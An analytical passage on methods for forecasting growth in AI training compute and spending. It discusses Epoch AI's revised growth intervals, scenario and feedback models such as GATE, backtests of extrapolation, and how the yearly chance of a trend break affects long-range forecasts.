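In October 2023 Epoch AI changed the distribution for spending growth. The old 80 percent interval, based on the very largest training runs, was 34 to 91 percent a year. The new one, based on all significant runs, was 146 to 246 percent. The intervals do not overlap, although each was meant to contain the true value with 80 percent probability. Over five years, the old interval gives growth of 4-fold to 25-fold, and the new one gives 90-fold to 500-fold. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, an increase of 250 percent, which is just above the new interval.

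A Monte Carlo interval covers only the uncertainty the modeler included. Larger models are also harder to check. For example, the Direct Approach's published specification still lists the old rate of spending growth and, presumably by mistake, gives the 250-fold cap on gains from specialized hardware as a minimum instead of a maximum.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines Monte Carlo draws with scenarios. It forecasts how many notable models will exceed a given amount of training compute, which matters for laws that apply above a fixed threshold. Price-performance, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute across models have probability distributions. The three scenarios differ in the hardware cost of the largest run, the number of notable models released each year, and how many of those come close to the largest:

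| Scenario | Largest training cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

Scenarios are useful when nobody can defend a probability. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, AI disappoints, and investment stops growing. Readers can follow and dispute that sequence of events more easily than a curve that averages it with other outcomes. But Epoch AI does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, so they do not show how likely a stall is.

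This model also includes a check on total power use, which a trend line lacks. Epoch AI added up the power needed to train all the AI models it predicted, found the 2030 total unreasonably high, and lowered the median cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Epoch AI still describes the median scenario as a continuation of the 4.6-fold yearly growth in compute, with investment growing about threefold a year from $3 billion at the start of 2025. But threefold growth would reach about $730 billion in five years, and reaching $200 billion takes only 2.3-fold growth. At that rate, with the model's median improvements in hardware and training time, compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, so the median scenario already includes a slowdown.

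The forecast also depends on an assumption about how the inputs move together. As with Cotra's three factors, if threefold errors in spending, price-performance and run length always go in the same direction, they multiply to a 27-fold error in compute. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and an equally likely error in compute is a factor of 6.7. Epoch AI acknowledges that high investment might speed up hardware progress or shorten training runs, and that its model leaves out these links.

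### Letting returns pay for growth

Some simulations model those links directly, so they calculate spending instead of taking it as an input. Davidson built one in 2023 by extending Cotra's framework. In his model, as AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in hardware and software research, computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve, which makes it possible to train more capable AI. His central estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes a website where anyone can change the parameters.

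Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), covers the whole economy. Investment buys chips, data centers and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. The model includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive, and limits such as the supply of energy.

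In *GATE*, a single imaginary planner decides how much the economy invests each year to make consumption over time as valuable as possible. In the basic version, the planner foresees everything perfectly. Real companies don't know what the next model will earn, cannot collect all the benefits their research gives to others, and have to persuade lenders. *GATE* has optional settings for the first two problems. In one, investors are unsure how much compute automation requires and revise their beliefs as results arrive. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to slow investment. *GATE* leaves out the supply of training data, competition between companies, and productivity growth outside AI.

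Feedback can make growth speed up or slow down, depending on numbers that are hard to measure. In a simple example, a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on training, and its revenue is proportional to the previous year's training compute raised to a power α. A dollar buys 49 percent more computation each year, which is 0.17 orders of magnitude. Then, in orders of magnitude,

next year's growth = α × this year's growth + 0.17

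If compute has just grown fivefold in a year, the next five years depend on how much revenue a doubling of compute brings:

| Extra revenue from doubling compute | α | Growth of compute over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 41 percent | 0.5 | 120 times |
| 68 percent | 0.75 | 3,000 times |
| 74 percent | 0.8 | 7,600 times |
| 100 percent | 1 | 1.2 million times |

At 68 percent the old trend continues, and small departures from that figure make growth speed up or slow down. Forecasters cannot tell from AI companies' revenue which row is right, because revenue also reflects better algorithms, lower prices and new customers. A feedback model is the best tool for exploring what would happen if AI began to pay for its own growth, but using one to forecast training costs replaces one uncertain growth rate with several uncertain parameters.

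Epoch AI notes in its description of the Direct Approach that extrapolative models may give wider ranges than models with feedback, and may overestimate the chance of very long timelines. Narrower ranges are better only if the feedback parameters are right.

### Testing a method on the past

Forecasters can compare methods by backtesting them. They give each method only the data available at some past date, then score its forecast against what happened.

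Epoch AI backtested its forecasts of model counts using data up to 2019 and up to 2022, and compared the predictions with the number of new models in 2024. At the four highest compute thresholds, the two-year forecast was off by 5 models on average and the five-year forecast by 8.5. The test extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment and prices, so the result supports the trend more than it supports the scenarios.

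The next table does the same for the compute of the largest models. The 2018 forecasts start from OpenAI's trend line at the end of 2017, and the 2022 forecasts start from the end of Sevilla and colleagues' large-scale trend:

| Method | 2018 forecast of GPT-4 | 2022 forecast of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the measured trend | 80 times too high | 1.3 to 24 times too low |
| Switch to a 24-month doubling time | 700 times too low | 240 times too low |
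| Assume no further growth | 4,000 times too low | 1,250 times too low |

The range in the top row comes from the two growth rates published in 2022. Extrapolation is more accurate in both columns, but the 2018 result depends on the starting point. If both forecasts had started from AlphaGo Zero, using the compute OpenAI estimated for it at the time, extrapolation would have been over 4,000 times too high, while the 24-month doubling time would have been only 20 times too low.

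A fair backtest also has to use the data that were available when the forecast was made. With Epoch AI's later compute estimates for nearly the same systems, OpenAI's doubling time lengthens to 4.6 months. That reduces projected growth over five years by a factor of 24 and would have removed most of the error in the 2018 extrapolation. Nobody had those estimates in 2018, so a backtest on today's revised data makes extrapolation look more accurate than it was.

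Scoring should cover the range as well as the central forecast. A good 90 percent band contains the outcome nine times out of ten. For the 2018 forecast, with K = 0.3 and five past changes, the random-walk band is a factor of 40 either way if K is known and a factor of 120 if the forecaster estimates it. An 80-fold miss is outside the narrower band but inside the wider one. A single forecast cannot show which band is better, and the history of training compute is long enough for only a few separate five-year forecasts. Farmer and Lafond solved this problem by pooling 53 technologies, but there is no comparable group of industries in which spending tripled every year.

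Different forecasting methods tend to make similar errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on Moore's law with those based on Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two errors had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging the forecasts would have canceled little of the error.

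### The case for simple extrapolation

Extrapolation has a better short-term record than its critics often admit. It came close for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, though the growth rate was fitted partly to those models, and a trend line would have easily beaten the superforecasters' forecast of spending. Epoch AI points out that the trends behind its projections stayed quite stable through 15 years of large changes in how developers built AI. A trend also reflects many things a forecaster cannot model separately, including the ability of engineers and investors to overcome obstacles that look serious to outsiders.

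This record is compatible with a break that is certain to come eventually. If annual growth has a 10 percent chance each year of falling from fivefold to twofold for good, someone who predicts every January that the break will come that year will be wrong nine times out of ten, even though a break within seven years is more likely than not. The trend has a 59 percent chance of holding for five years, so the median forecast for that period is the trend itself, 3,100-fold growth. But there is also a 10 percent chance that the break comes right away and compute grows only 32-fold over those five years. After ten years, the median forecast is about one-fortieth of the trend.

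The yearly chance of a break therefore matters little for next year's forecast and a great deal for one ten years out:

| Yearly chance of a break | Median after ten years, compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | 2.5 times lower |
| 10 percent | 40 times lower |
| 20 percent | 600 times lower |

The past gives only a rough estimate of the yearly chance of a break in the growth rate. Growth at the frontier seems to have slowed once between 2012 and 2026, around 2018, and one break in 14 years suggests a chance of about 7 percent a year. But if the true chance were 20 percent a year, about a fifth of 14-year periods would have no more than one break. The chance has probably also risen since 2018, because each further year of fivefold growth is harder to supply and pay for than the one before.
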